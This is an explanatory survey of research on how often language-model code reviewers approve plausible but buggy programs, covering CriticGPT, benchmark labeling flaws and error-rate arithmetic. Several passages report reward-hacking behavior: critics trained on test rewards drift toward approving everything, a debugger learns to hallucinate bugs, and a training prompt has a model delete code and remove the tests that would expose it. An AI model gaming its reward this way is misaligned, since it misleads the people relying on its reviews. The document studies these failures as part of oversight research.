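# How often language-model code reviewers approve plausible but buggy programs

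## What does it mean for a model reviewer to pass a buggy program?

In code review, a second person reads a change to a program before it joins the shared code. The reviewer looks for defects, checks that the change does what someone asked for, and considers how easily others could maintain it. Large language models, which generate text and code from a written prompt, now do part of this work. The pressure to use them comes mostly from coding agents, models that edit files and run commands on their own and produce changes faster than people can read them. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, cite telemetry from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per change rose 91% in teams that had adopted AI heavily. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, discuss the extreme case, a "lights-off" factory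 where models write and review the code with little human supervision.

A model reviewer is a language model that reads code and the task the code should fulfil, then returns a verdict, a list of problems, or both. A critic is a reviewer that writes a critique, and developers often train it specially for that job. Either can wrongly flag good code, but in a lights-off factory it is worse to approve an incorrect program that reads well and perhaps passes some tests.

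### What goes in and what comes out

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, used the simplest arrangement. They gave each model only a requirement in plain English and one Python function, and asked for a yes or no answer on whether the function met the requirement. Two longer versions of the prompt also asked for a reason, or for a reason and a corrected function. The model could not run any code.

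Professional review usually starts from a pull request, a change to a shared code base that someone submits for review before merging it. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) defines the task formally. The input is the pull request (its commits, the combined difference between old and new code, and details such as title and author) plus the code base as it stood before the change. The output is a set of review comments, each paired with code that resolves the problem. Yang and colleagues put each model reviewer in a sealed copy of the repository, where it could explore files and experiment. They did not tell it that the change contained a bug, and they required it to list its findings in order of severity.

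Shen and colleagues added a pass-or-fail verdict. Their reviewer received the text of a bug report, the repository with a candidate patch applied, and a command line on which it could write and run its own tests. It then had to give its verdict and list its findings. The instructions allowed it to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. It could mention matters of style only as feedback.

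These set-ups measure different skills. A model that sees one function and one sentence cannot check how the rest of a program calls the function, and a model that only writes comments cannot approve a buggy program. Commercial tools have been moving from comments towards verdicts. Copilot, the assistant of the code-hosting company GitHub, labels the severity of each comment High, Medium or Low. By default, it leaves a "Comment" review, which does not count as an approval. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), since September 2026 every Copilot review also assesses whether the change is ready, and a repository's owners can let its approval count towards the number they require. Owners who turn that on make the model part of a review gate, where the reviewer's verdict decides whether a change goes forward.

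### A program that passes the obvious test

Suppose a user wants a Python function that returns *n* separate, empty lists, and receives this:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The example comes from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, in which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic to find bugs of this sort. The code looks right, and it passes a test that calls the function with 3 and checks that the result has length 3. It also passes a test that compares the result with a list of three empty lists, because Python compares lists by their contents.

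But the function makes only one inner list and refers to it *n* times, so if the user appends the number 3 to the first list, all three lists contain a 3. Python's *Issue #23406*, a correction to the language's documentation, explains that multiplying a sequence references its items repeatedly rather than copying them, and warns that this "often haunts new Python programmers". Building a new list on each pass of a loop fixes the bug.

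A passing review of this function might read: "Approved. Returns a list of n empty lists as requested, in one clear line." A useful critique would quote the multiplication, explain that every position holds the same list, give the append case as proof and offer the loop. Other critiques sound diligent but don't help. One in McAleese and colleagues' illustration says only that the function's name is not very descriptive, which is a nitpick, meaning a trivial and arguable complaint. A reviewer could also report a hallucinated bug, meaning a problem the code does not have, such as a crash when *n* is negative. Python treats a negative count as zero here, so the function returns an empty list.

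### How anyone knows the program is wrong

In McAleese and colleagues' illustration, the request is for a "list of n lists" and does not include the word "separate". Almost any user would want separate lists, but someone could argue that the function does what the request literally says. Every study that measures reviewers needs a way to decide whether such a program is buggy. Some use tests or a reference program, known as the test oracle, while others rely on later bug fixes or human judgement. All of these methods mislabel some code.

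Wrong code can pass tests that check too little, like the length test. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated Jin and Chen's study and found that the released test code for one of its three benchmarks defined its checks but never called them. As a result, all 533 programs labelled correct in that benchmark, a collection of short exercises called Mostly Basic Programming Problems, passed, and so did 252 of the programs labelled buggy. When Farrag made the checks run, 507 of the programs labelled correct passed, and none of those labelled buggy did.

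Good code can also fail tests. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested reviewers on short modules in Verilog, a language for describing hardware, and counted a module as buggy if it failed in simulation. Six of the 120 "buggy" modules had correct logic and failed only because of how the simulator handled delays and start-up. Those six accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent approvals of buggy code across twelve models. When reviewers rarely approve buggy code, a few mislabeled programs can account for half the measured failures.

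A reference program, a solution trusted to be correct, lets researchers compare outputs on many more inputs than anyone would write by hand, but it can itself be wrong. One exercise in Farrag's audit calls for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. The reference returns 6 for an input of 7, but 6 factorial is 720, which is not divisible by 7. In all, Farrag found 79 programs that had passed the audit as correct but failed on inputs their requirements allowed. Correcting the labels lowered the share of correct programs that reviewers rejected when giving only a verdict from 10.6% to 3.7%. Farrag looked hardest at programs that reviewers had rejected, so more of the programs they accepted may still be wrongly labeled correct. The study would have scored each of those approvals of buggy code as a success.

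Tests that researchers derive from a reference solution can also be too strict, because they may require that solution's incidental choices. Shen and colleagues rechecked the labels on their 90 patches and changed eleven. They relabeled eight "wrong" patches as correct, seven because the failing test checked a detail that the bug report never specified, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message, and one because the test was broken. They relabeled three "correct" patches as wrong. A model then classified the 55 patches still labeled wrong and flagged 32 as possibly failing a test for something the bug report doesn't require.

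Later bug fixes avoid this problem, since somebody cared enough about the defect to repair it. Yang and colleagues took bug fixes from a project's history, found the earlier change that had last touched the repaired lines, and treated that change as the one a reviewer should have stopped. This method wrongly blames a cleanup that only moved a faulty line. A model screened 1,168 pairs of fixes and earlier changes and kept 736. After further filtering, the researchers checked 40 bugs from the finished collection by hand and judged 37 valid. Because a change that nobody has repaired may still contain an unreported bug, researchers can use a history of fixes to measure how many known bugs a reviewer finds, but not how often the reviewer rejects good code.

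The remaining option is to rely on human judgment. Yang and colleagues drew some of their bugs from comments that human reviewers made before merging and that the code's author then acted on. They filtered these comments heavily because many human comments are quibbles. Experts also do not agree very well. When Pereira and colleagues had three experienced developers label the same 60 reviews, agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 would be perfect.

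### The error rates, and a trap in their names

A reviewer's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong programs that it approves, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct programs that it rejects. The two rates have different denominators, so they need not add up to any fixed total.

Neither the false acceptance rate nor the false rejection rate means much alone. A reviewer that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero. In Mahmud's tests, GPT-4.1 accepted only 1.8% of the buggy modules, but it also rejected 58.8% of the correct ones.

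The meaning of "false positive" differs between papers. Jin and Chen treat a correct program as the positive case, so their false positives are buggy programs that a model accepted. Mahmud treats a buggy program as the positive case, which makes a false positive a correct program that a model rejected. The false positive rates in these two papers therefore measure opposite errors. Shen and colleagues avoid the term and use "false success" for accepting a wrong patch and "false alarm" for rejecting a correct one.

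For reviews that consist of comments, the usual measure is bug recall, the share of known bugs that a review points out. Pereira and colleagues call it the known-defect detection rate and count a bug as found if any comment identifies it. Yang and colleagues count a bug only if it appears among the first *k* findings, five for example, reasoning that developers have limited attention. The false acceptance rate can't be calculated from bug recall, because a reviewer can point out a bug and still approve the program, or reject a buggy program without mentioning the bug.

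### Missing it, waving it through, blaming the wrong thing

The plainest failure is not noticing. A review that approves `n_lists` and contains nothing about the shared list has simply missed the defect.

A reviewer may instead notice the defect and approve the program anyway, as happened in 111 of the 290 approvals of wrong patches that Shen and colleagues examined. Sometimes this happens because the model has to give its verdict before its reasoning. Mahmud's standard prompt required that order, and in 15 responses a model gave one verdict and then reasoned to the opposite one. One of these responses passed a circuit that should have computed XNOR, then explained that the circuit computed XOR and was therefore buggy. In other cases the reviewer may have treated the defect as outside the scope of the request. A developer who reads the whole review will still see the warning, but a gate that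 checks only the verdict will let the program through.

A reviewer can also reject a buggy program for the wrong reason, which looks like a success if only verdicts are counted. The program's author then tries to fix something that wasn't broken and may well submit the same bug again. Mahmud describes a module with a faulty reset. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged the module, but they cited a legal piece of syntax as the error and did not mention the reset. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy modules as buggy but explained only 41% of them correctly.

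How common this is depends partly on how one marks the explanations. Jin and Chen had a model judge whether each reason matched the benchmark's category for the bug, such as "operator misuse". When the verdict was right, between 38% and 75% of the reasons matched, although more than 90% described the visible symptom correctly. Farrag's judges, also models, checked whether the explanation pointed to the faulty piece of code, and it did in 99.5% of correct rejections. Farrag's reviewers were also newer, so the marking cannot account for the whole gap. Farrag's criterion is closer to what a programmer needs, since a programmer can fix the right line without knowing the bug's category. Explanations identify the defect less often on harder material. In Shen and colleagues' study, 36 of 205 rejections of wrong patches named something other than the defect that the failing test checked, though some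 of those complaints may describe real defects that the test does not cover.

### What an approval is worth

Someone who relies on a review gate wants to know how much of the approved code is correct. That depends on both the reviewer's error rates and how much of the incoming code is wrong.

Let *w* be the share of submissions that are wrong, *r* the false rejection rate and *a* the false acceptance rate. Correct programs make up 1 − *w* of what arrives, and the reviewer approves 1 − *r* of them. Wrong programs make up *w*, and the reviewer approves *a* of those. The share of approved programs that are correct is therefore

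(1 − w)(1 − r) / ((1 − w)(1 − r) + w·a)

If 200 of 1,000 submissions are wrong, *r* = 0.05 and *a* = 0.5, the reviewer approves 760 of the 800 correct programs and 100 of the 200 wrong ones. About 88% of the 860 approved programs are correct, compared with 80% if there were no reviewer. Roughly one in nine approved programs is still wrong, even though the reviewer rejects half of the wrong programs and few of the correct ones.

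The same result can be expressed as odds. Before review, the odds that a program is correct are 4 to 1. Approval multiplies them by (1 − *r*)/*a*, here 1.9, which gives 7.6 to 1. Eliminating false rejections would raise the multiplier only to 2, and the share of approved programs that are correct to about 89%. To reach 99% with the same incoming code and the same *r*, the false acceptance rate *a* would have to fall from 50% to below 4%. The quality of approved code therefore depends far more on *a* than on *r*. False rejection matters mainly because developers lose time over good code.

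Measured values of *a* vary widely. Shen and colleagues assumed that 16.7% of incoming patches were wrong, so 83.3% would be correct with no reviewer. Among the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 accepted, 87.5% were correct at low effort and 91.2% at high effort. Even at high effort, it approved 45% of the wrong patches. Farrag's reviewers, which read short functions with mostly planted bugs (bugs deliberately added to working code), approved only about 1% of the buggy programs. If 10% of submissions were buggy, about 99.9% of the programs they approved would be correct. The remaining problem would be false rejection, since they would reject about 3.3 correct programs per 100 submissions, along with 9.9 buggy ones. If 30% of submissions were buggy, correct programs would make up about 8% of the same reviewers' rejections instead of 25%.

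The formula works only if *a* applies to the bugs that reach the reviewer. A team that runs its tests before review has already removed the bugs those tests catch, so it needs the false acceptance rate for the remaining bugs.

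## How well does a trained critic find planted bugs and natural ones?

In June 2024, OpenAI published the study that set the pattern for this research. McAleese and colleagues trained a critic called CriticGPT to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and training then pushes ChatGPT towards answers that the reward model scores highly. When a rater misses a bug, the training can reward ChatGPT for writing it.

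CriticGPT belonged to the GPT-4 family, and much stronger models have since overtaken it, so its catch rates are a poor guide to what reviewers can do now. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), who built OpenAI's later reviewer, wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. Researchers still plant bugs to train and test reviewers, as CriticGPT's developers did, and they still have to ask whether planted bugs resemble the ones that models make by accident.

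### Planting a bug and learning from it

Almost all the material came from ChatGPT's training data. Each item was a user's question and an answer that was at least half Python by line count. The researchers kept only the largest block of code from each answer.

A contractor then edited the code to plant a subtle bug, as in the paper's faulty `n_lists` function, and wrote a description of the bug as if they had caught it in code review. Next they ran an existing critic on the altered program and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic found the bug too easily, the contractor was supposed to plant a subtler one. Nobody enforced this rule strictly, but the bugs became noticeably harder for both the researchers and the models to find. The team replaced the critic twice during collection, so contractors planted some bugs to get past ChatGPT and others to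 get past an early CriticGPT.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a hallucinated bug, and how good it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The training relied on contractors' judgment and used no test suite, but the planted bug gave contractors a known error to check each critique against.

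The main argument for planting bugs is that a rater who has been told of a bug can see which critiques found it. Many ChatGPT answers contain no serious bug, and when one does, the rater may not know about it. Contractors agreed much more about whether a critique mentioned the known bug than about whether it contained nitpicks or hallucinated bugs. The paper's token counts imply that the training data held about 7,300 altered programs and 5,700 unaltered ones.

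McAleese and colleagues also trained critics on the unaltered programs alone. These critics did much worse on both planted bugs and natural ones (those ChatGPT had introduced unprompted). The researchers suspected that raters without a known bug to refer to disagreed too often for the reward model to learn much. This evidence is thinner than the rest of the study, since GPT-4 stood in for the human raters and the paper gives no figures. If the result holds, training on planted bugs helps a critic find natural ones too.

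### Trading more findings against more false ones

A critique that lists many problems is more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include something false. In this study, the models that hallucinated more bugs also caught more real ones. The researchers added a search step, Force Sampling Beam Search, to set that balance without retraining the critic.

CriticGPT's critiques consist of quoted passages of code, each followed by a comment. The search begins by forcing the critic to open a quotation, so that it has to pick some piece of code to criticize. It samples four continuations and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then forces another quotation onto each of those two, samples four continuations of each, and again keeps the best two. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidate critiques, and the search returns the one with the highest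 value of

reward model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

In a made-up example, one critique quotes two passages and scores 2.0, while another quotes four and scores 1.4. If the length modifier adds 0.2 per quoted passage, the shorter critique wins by 2.4 to 2.2. If it adds 0.5, the longer one wins by 3.4 to 3.0. A higher modifier therefore yields more reported problems, including some that the reward model scores lower. The researchers tried four settings, which gave between two and five quoted passages on average, and used the one that gave four for most results. They did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required collecting separate ratings at each setting and training on them, which was too expensive.

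### Results on planted bugs

One of the two test sets contained programs with planted bugs, all held out from training. On this set, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones more than 80% of the time. Only the paper's charts show the share of bugs caught. Judging by the 70% and 80% axis marks on the chart comparing the models, the model critics caught very roughly three-quarters of the planted bugs. Contractors working alone caught far fewer, mostly because they wrote shorter reviews.

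To measure how much the training helped, the researchers built a series of smaller critics, starting from models with one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pre-training compute (the computation spent on learning to predict text, before any specialized training). They plotted how often each one missed a planted bug and did the same for ChatGPT models that were only prompted for a critique. Extending the ChatGPT line, they estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT without search. They called the extrapolation naive, and it also favors CriticGPT, which had trained on bugs of the same kind.

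In a side experiment, the researchers trained classifiers only to judge whether someone had tampered with a program. Critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. A model that gives the wrong verdict on a program may therefore still find the bug when it has to write about particular lines.

### Results on natural bugs

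The second test set contained natural bugs. In each case, a rater had given ChatGPT's program a low score and described a clear problem with it. These bugs were less severe on average than the planted ones. They were also easier for people to find, as expected, since a person had already found each one.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons on this set, and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. The two figures are easy to confuse because both round to 63%. The paper's abstract gives the comparison with humans, while OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), gives the one with ChatGPT. The paper reports 69% confidence intervals, which are about half as wide as the usual 95% ones. A 95% interval for the comparison with humans would run from about 58% to 67%, so the preference is real but modest. It also doesn't measure how many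 bugs CriticGPT caught. OpenAI attributed the advantage over ChatGPT partly to fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs, so contractors could prefer a critique that found no additional bugs.

Without search, CriticGPT was better than ChatGPT at catching planted bugs, but its critiques of programs with natural bugs could be less comprehensive. According to McAleese and colleagues, it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. ChatGPT had also received much more training overall. Compared with a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar budget, CriticGPT reported fewer false problems and missed fewer real ones, including on natural bugs. Training on planted bugs therefore helped with natural bugs but left gaps, some of which the search step filled by producing longer critiques.

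The natural set also leaves out every bug the raters overlooked. In Yang and colleagues' study, the best reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before a change was merged, but 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards. A test made of bugs that people have already noticed therefore probably overstates how well a critic finds the rest.

To look for overlooked errors, researchers ran CriticGPT, without search, on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. Whenever the critique reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the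 time.

The 24% and 6% figures are hard to compare because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. If the critic had flagged a quarter of all the answers, the errors it found would be 6% of the total, the same share that second raters found unaided. Some contractors may also have accepted a problem that the critic had hallucinated. Still, the critic found hundreds of errors that a first rater had missed, and a reviewer with limited time to recheck answers would do better to start with the ones it flags.

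The critics did poorly on hard competition problems, where a test suite rather than a rater had identified the wrong programs. An early critic of GPT-4's size could not spot the bugs in ChatGPT's failed solutions. The researchers suspected this was because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get solutions but sampled each critique only once.

### Do planted bugs predict performance on natural ones?

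McAleese and colleagues reported that planted bugs were harder to find than natural ones, at least for people. The cleanest later comparison, by Mahmud, suggests the opposite for language models. Mahmud took 42 hardware designs, each with two buggy versions. One had a natural bug written by a code-generating model, and the other had a bug planted by a program that changed a single operator. Twelve models reviewed both versions of each design, making 504 judgments of each kind. They approved 28 of the natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of the planted ones (1.8%), and ten of the twelve approved natural bugs more often. The models also saw the same correct version of each design in both conditions and rejected it about equally often (22% and 21% of the time), so the difference was not simply due to a greater tendency to reject code in the planted condition.

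Mahmud suggests this is because a swapped operator changes one visible token, whereas a model's own bug sits inside code that the model generated to look right. The three-to-one ratio is less certain than its direction because misses were rare and one weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, accounted for 30 of the 59 on the benchmark's main set of 114 buggy modules (97 with natural bugs and 17 with faults that engineers planted by hand). Most of the other models missed so few bugs of either kind that their individual differences mean little.

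These two results are compatible because the planted bugs were so different. A contractor who has to get past a critic will look for something subtle, while a program that flips comparison signs does so regardless of how easy the bug is to spot. Whether a planted set is too easy or too hard depends on who or what planted the bugs, so a catch rate on planted bugs should come with that detail.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) found a much larger gap between planted and real bugs. It tested five models on 100 small changes with planted bugs and 50 bug-fix pull requests from well-known projects. Models were graded by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of bugs found with the share of reported problems that are real. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones. The paper concluded that synthetic tests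 may overstate ability twelvefold.

That conclusion is too strong. The planted changes had a median length of 5 lines and the real ones 117, so size alone could account for much of the drop. The labels are a bigger worry, because the researchers counted every piece of code that a fix removed or changed as a bug, although many fixes also tidy up nearby code. Each real pull request was also itself the fix, so a reviewer who saw it as merged was looking at code that no longer had the bug. The researchers' own check on a separate benchmark suggests how much these problems matter. On 50 real pull requests with problems that people had picked out by hand, the same model scored 0.364, which is still well below 0.847 but more than five times its score with the automatic labels.

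Another way to judge planted bugs is to test whether people can tell them from real ones. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), eleven people with Python experience gave 377 judgments on a mix of real GitHub bugs and synthetic ones. They were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, and mistook more than half of the synthetic bugs for real ones. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) likewise reports no evidence that experts can reliably pick out model-injected bugs. These tests are useful for detecting crude planting, but they don't show whether catch rates on planted bugs carry over to real ones, because a bug can look natural to a person and still be easier for a model to find.

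*BugPilot* (2025) collected bugs that coding agents introduced by accident while trying to add features to existing programs. These bugs were harder for other agents to fix than deliberately planted ones, and agents trained on them learned more from each example. The task was repair rather than review, but the result fits Mahmud's finding that accidental bugs are harder for models than simple deliberate ones.

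The CriticGPT paper proposed a different remedy, which was to train models to plant the bugs, in the hope that these would be closer to a model's usual mistakes. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a version of this for training bug fixers. Under one of its prompts, a model deletes several files or chunks of code and then removes the tests that would reveal the damage. Restoring that much missing code is demanding practice for a bug fixer, but it seems unlikely to resemble finding a plausible line that is slightly wrong.

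### Critics trained on test results

CriticGPT needed contractors at every stage. Most later critics were trained using tests, which cost little to run and work as easily on natural bugs as on planted ones.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic on programs written by a generator model. After the generator attempted a programming problem, the critic commented on the attempt and the generator revised its program. The critic earned a reward if the revised program passed the tests, but it did not have the test results when it wrote its comments. Before this stage, the researchers had trained the critic, without giving it test results, to produce critiques similar to examples written by a model that had them.

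The generator and the critic both started from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. On a set of hard competition problems, the generator alone solved 7.9%. Revising after a critique from the untrained model raised this to 8.4%, and after one from the trained critic to 11.8%. Five rounds of critique and revision brought it to 16.2%. Revisions broke a correct program on 0.9% of problems with the trained critic, compared with 1.8% with the untrained one. The gains were smaller elsewhere, and with GPT-4o as the generator on another set of recent problems, one critique from the trained critic led to fewer problems solved (33.4%) than one from the untrained critic (35.4%).

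The better repairs mostly did not come from better detection. Xie and colleagues also measured how well the critic's verdicts separated passing programs from failing ones. The average F1 score over the two groups rose from 61 to 69 out of 100, and nearly all of that rise came from the example critiques. Reinforcement learning added only about half a point, although it produced the whole improvement in repairs. This is understandable because the critic is rewarded whenever the revision passes, even if it never identified the original bug. Its advice often led to substantial rewrites, and the revised programs resembled the originals less than they did after the untrained model's critiques.

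*SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) trained a reviewer to judge whether a coding agent had succeeded at a task from the whole record of its work, including its commands and their output. In reinforcement learning, the reviewer earned +1 if its verdict agreed with the tests and −1 if not. All the failures were natural, since they came from real attempts by a single agent. Before training, the 30-billion-parameter model approved nearly everything and flagged only 51 of 14,704 failed runs. A first stage of training on GPT-5.5's explanations of why one run succeeded and another failed raised the share of failed runs it flagged to 62%, but lowered the share of successful runs it recognized to 67%. Reinforcement learning then raised these shares to 64% and 85%.

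Overall accuracy rose from 57% to 78%. Since 66% of the runs were successful, a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 66%, the same as the model after the first stage. Of the runs the final model approves, 82% are successful. Training corrected the model's extreme tendency to approve, but the final model still approves 36% of failed runs, a false acceptance rate that would be too high for a review gate.

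A program can pass any number of tests and still be wrong, so basing a critic's reward on tests also rewards it for answering "correct" on every buggy program that the tests miss. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when this pushes a model towards approving everything. Let *b* be the reward for answering "correct", *r* the reward for answering "buggy" with an input on which the program fails, and *p* the chance that the model's proposed input makes the program fail. When a buggy program passes the tests, the reward for approving it is always *b*, while the average reward for honestly trying to find a failing input is *pr*. Roughly speaking, training favors honesty when *pr*/*b* is above 1.

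For one small code model, *p* was 0.735 before training, so if a working counterexample earns a reward of 1, the reward for "correct" must stay below about 0.735. Across seven set-ups, including two code models, no run that kept the reward for "correct" below its limit ended with the model approving nearly everything. Setting the reward for "buggy" too high made the models reject correct programs instead. When it was twice the reward for "correct", the code models recognized correct programs about as well as before training, but when it was three times as high, they called only 45% and 52% of them correct. The usable range was therefore narrow. The buggy programs were short exercises with one planted change, and the models had only about three or four billion parameters. Harder code or larger models may shift the range, particularly its upper limit, but the basic problem will remain wherever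 tests are weak.

In *PreciseCoder* (2026), rewarding a debugging model only for passing unit tests raised its pass rate but also taught it to edit more lines than necessary and to hallucinate bugs in correct code. That reward doesn't penalize unnecessary edits as long as the program still passes.

Other researchers train a critic mainly to get a better programmer. In *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026), a coder and a critic learn from the same attempts, and the coder uses the critic's feedback only where the critic's prediction matches what happened when the program ran. *Critique-Coder* (2025) mixes coding practice with practice at judging whether solutions are correct. The model trained on this mixture scored 2.4 points higher on a coding benchmark than one trained on coding practice alone, while training on judgments alone did worse than coding practice alone. Both papers report gains in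 writing code, but those gains don't show how many bugs their critics would catch as reviewers.

OpenAI's own successor to CriticGPT went in another direction. Trębacz and colleagues trained a reviewer that can explore the whole repository and run code, and they deliberately gave up some recall so that developers would trust its comments. They wanted a comment only where its expected benefit exceeded its expected cost:

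P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

CriticGPT's search formula can add a bonus for each extra passage the critic quotes. The formula here subtracts a penalty for each extra comment, because a developer has to read and check it. The first suits someone collecting training data, who may accept false alarms to catch more bugs, and the second suits a developer, who will stop reading after too many of them.

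The later reviewer was also tested on natural bugs in human-written code and in code by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of the problems that people at OpenAI had already confirmed, it found a larger share in the human-written code, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computation. The difference was small in use, where authors changed the code after 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, against 53% on human ones. These rates measure whether comments were useful, but they don't account for bugs the reviewer never mentioned. The recall test is also limited, since it used only problems that an earlier model reviewer had raised and a person had then verified.

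## How often do reviewers approve short programs that fail their tests?

Reviewers given only a written requirement and one short function have approved wrong code at very different rates. In one older study, GPT-4-turbo approved half of the wrong Java functions. In a November 2026 study, six current models approved about 1% of the wrong functions. Models have improved, but the bugs in the newer study were probably also easier to find. Labeling mistakes inflated some of the figures published between the two studies.

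### Older reviewers

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models judge solutions to tasks from CoderEval, a set of Java and Python programming problems. The same models had written most of the solutions, so the bugs occurred naturally. The researchers first removed 86 tasks with unreliable tests, 59 because the reference solution failed them and 27 because a dummy function that did no work passed them. That left 374 tasks and 2,686 functions for each model to judge, including the human-written reference solutions.

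Their confusion matrices set each model's verdicts against the test results. These are the figures for the best model and one of the weakest:

| Reviewer | Language | Wrong functions approved | Correct functions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Java | 50% | 72% |
| GPT-4-turbo | Python | 35% | 46% |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | Java | 79% | 82% |

A reviewer that gave random verdicts would have the same figure in both columns, as DeepSeek Coder nearly did. GPT-4-turbo agreed with the tests more than any other model, but its approval was weak evidence that a function was correct, multiplying the odds by only 1.4 in Java (72% divided by 50%) and 1.3 in Python. If half of the incoming Java functions were correct, 59% of the approved ones would be correct.

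The researchers read 15 false acceptances from each model. In 37% of them, the reviewer overlooked wrong behavior. In 32%, it could not see other code that the function needed, and in 27%, the requirement was ambiguous. Missing code cannot be the main problem, though, because the models did no better on functions with no outside dependencies.

In a side experiment, Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had approved, and used a program to plant a bug in each. Each model approved at most 12% of the altered functions, whereas GPT-4-turbo had approved 50% and 35% of the functions that models had written incorrectly on their own. The comparison is somewhat skewed in the models' favor because the planted bugs were all in functions they had already judged correctly. GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones after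 harmless rewrites, such as renaming a variable, so some of its rejections of planted bugs may have been luck. Even so, a reviewer that catches most planted bugs can still approve many natural ones.

Jin and Chen used mostly planted bugs, and their false acceptance rates were much lower. They tested five models on 737 pairs of correct and buggy Python functions. HumanEval, a set of short exercises, supplied 164 pairs. Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP) supplied 533, and QuixBugs, a set of small algorithms with known defects, supplied 40. The paper's "FPR" is the false acceptance rate. When the prompt asked only for a verdict, the models approved these shares of the buggy functions:

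| Reviewer | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 10.3% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 3.6% | 27.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 40.0% |

The average approval rate across the table is 11.5%. Also asking for an explanation and a corrected function lowered the average to 7.9%. The rate rose only for Llama on QuixBugs.

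The models also rejected many correct functions, on average 41.9% with the short prompt and 60.7% with the long one. The longer prompt made the models stricter, but it didn't make an approval stronger evidence that a function was correct. Based on these averages, an approval multiplied the odds of correctness by about 5 with either prompt.

### What the label audit found

Before repeating the study, Farrag checked the labels on these programs, first counting how many different programs there were. The 533 MBPP pairs covered only 91 requirements, each with one program labeled correct, so each of those programs appeared in about six pairs. One wrong label could therefore count against the same reviewer about six times.

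Farrag then ran every program against the strongest public tests for its task. Of the programs labeled "correct," 17 of HumanEval's 164 and 8 of MBPP's 91 failed, and those 8 appeared 46 times in the original scoring. Jin and Chen had labeled each program by whether it was the original or the altered version, regardless of test results. MBPP's released checks had never run, so working checks would have exposed some of the wrong labels, though the broken checks did not cause them.

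The buggy programs in MBPP had worse problems. Of the 528 distinct ones, 277 did not compile, so Python could not run them at all. Most had broken indentation. Jin and Chen had made many of these programs by joining the start of a faulty version to the rest of the correct one, which may have broken the indentation. They instructed the reviewers to ignore indentation errors, but with the indentation repaired, 28 of the 277 programs were identical to a working solution. A reviewer that followed the instructions had to approve those 28, and the scoring counted each approval as a false acceptance.

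Farrag added Java translations of the HumanEval tasks and dropped programs that did not compile, had labels that disagreed with the tests, or could not be assessed by the tests. This left 1,036 audited programs, 612 buggy and 424 correct. In a last round, Farrag compared disputed programs with their written requirements and found the 79 defective programs among the "correct" ones. Many of the defective Java programs failed because of integer overflow or the way Java handles negative remainders. This round mainly affected the results for false rejection.

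The audit makes some of the earlier false acceptance figures hard to interpret. A perfect reviewer would have approved those 28 MBPP programs and so scored a false acceptance rate of about 5.3%. Three of Jin and Chen's five models scored no higher than that on MBPP. Their totals could mean that they approved almost no real bugs, or that they approved some real bugs and rejected some of the 28. HumanEval has the same problem on a smaller scale, because four of its 164 programs labeled buggy actually met their requirements. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each approved four HumanEval programs labeled buggy, but neither paper establishes whether these were the four that met their requirements.

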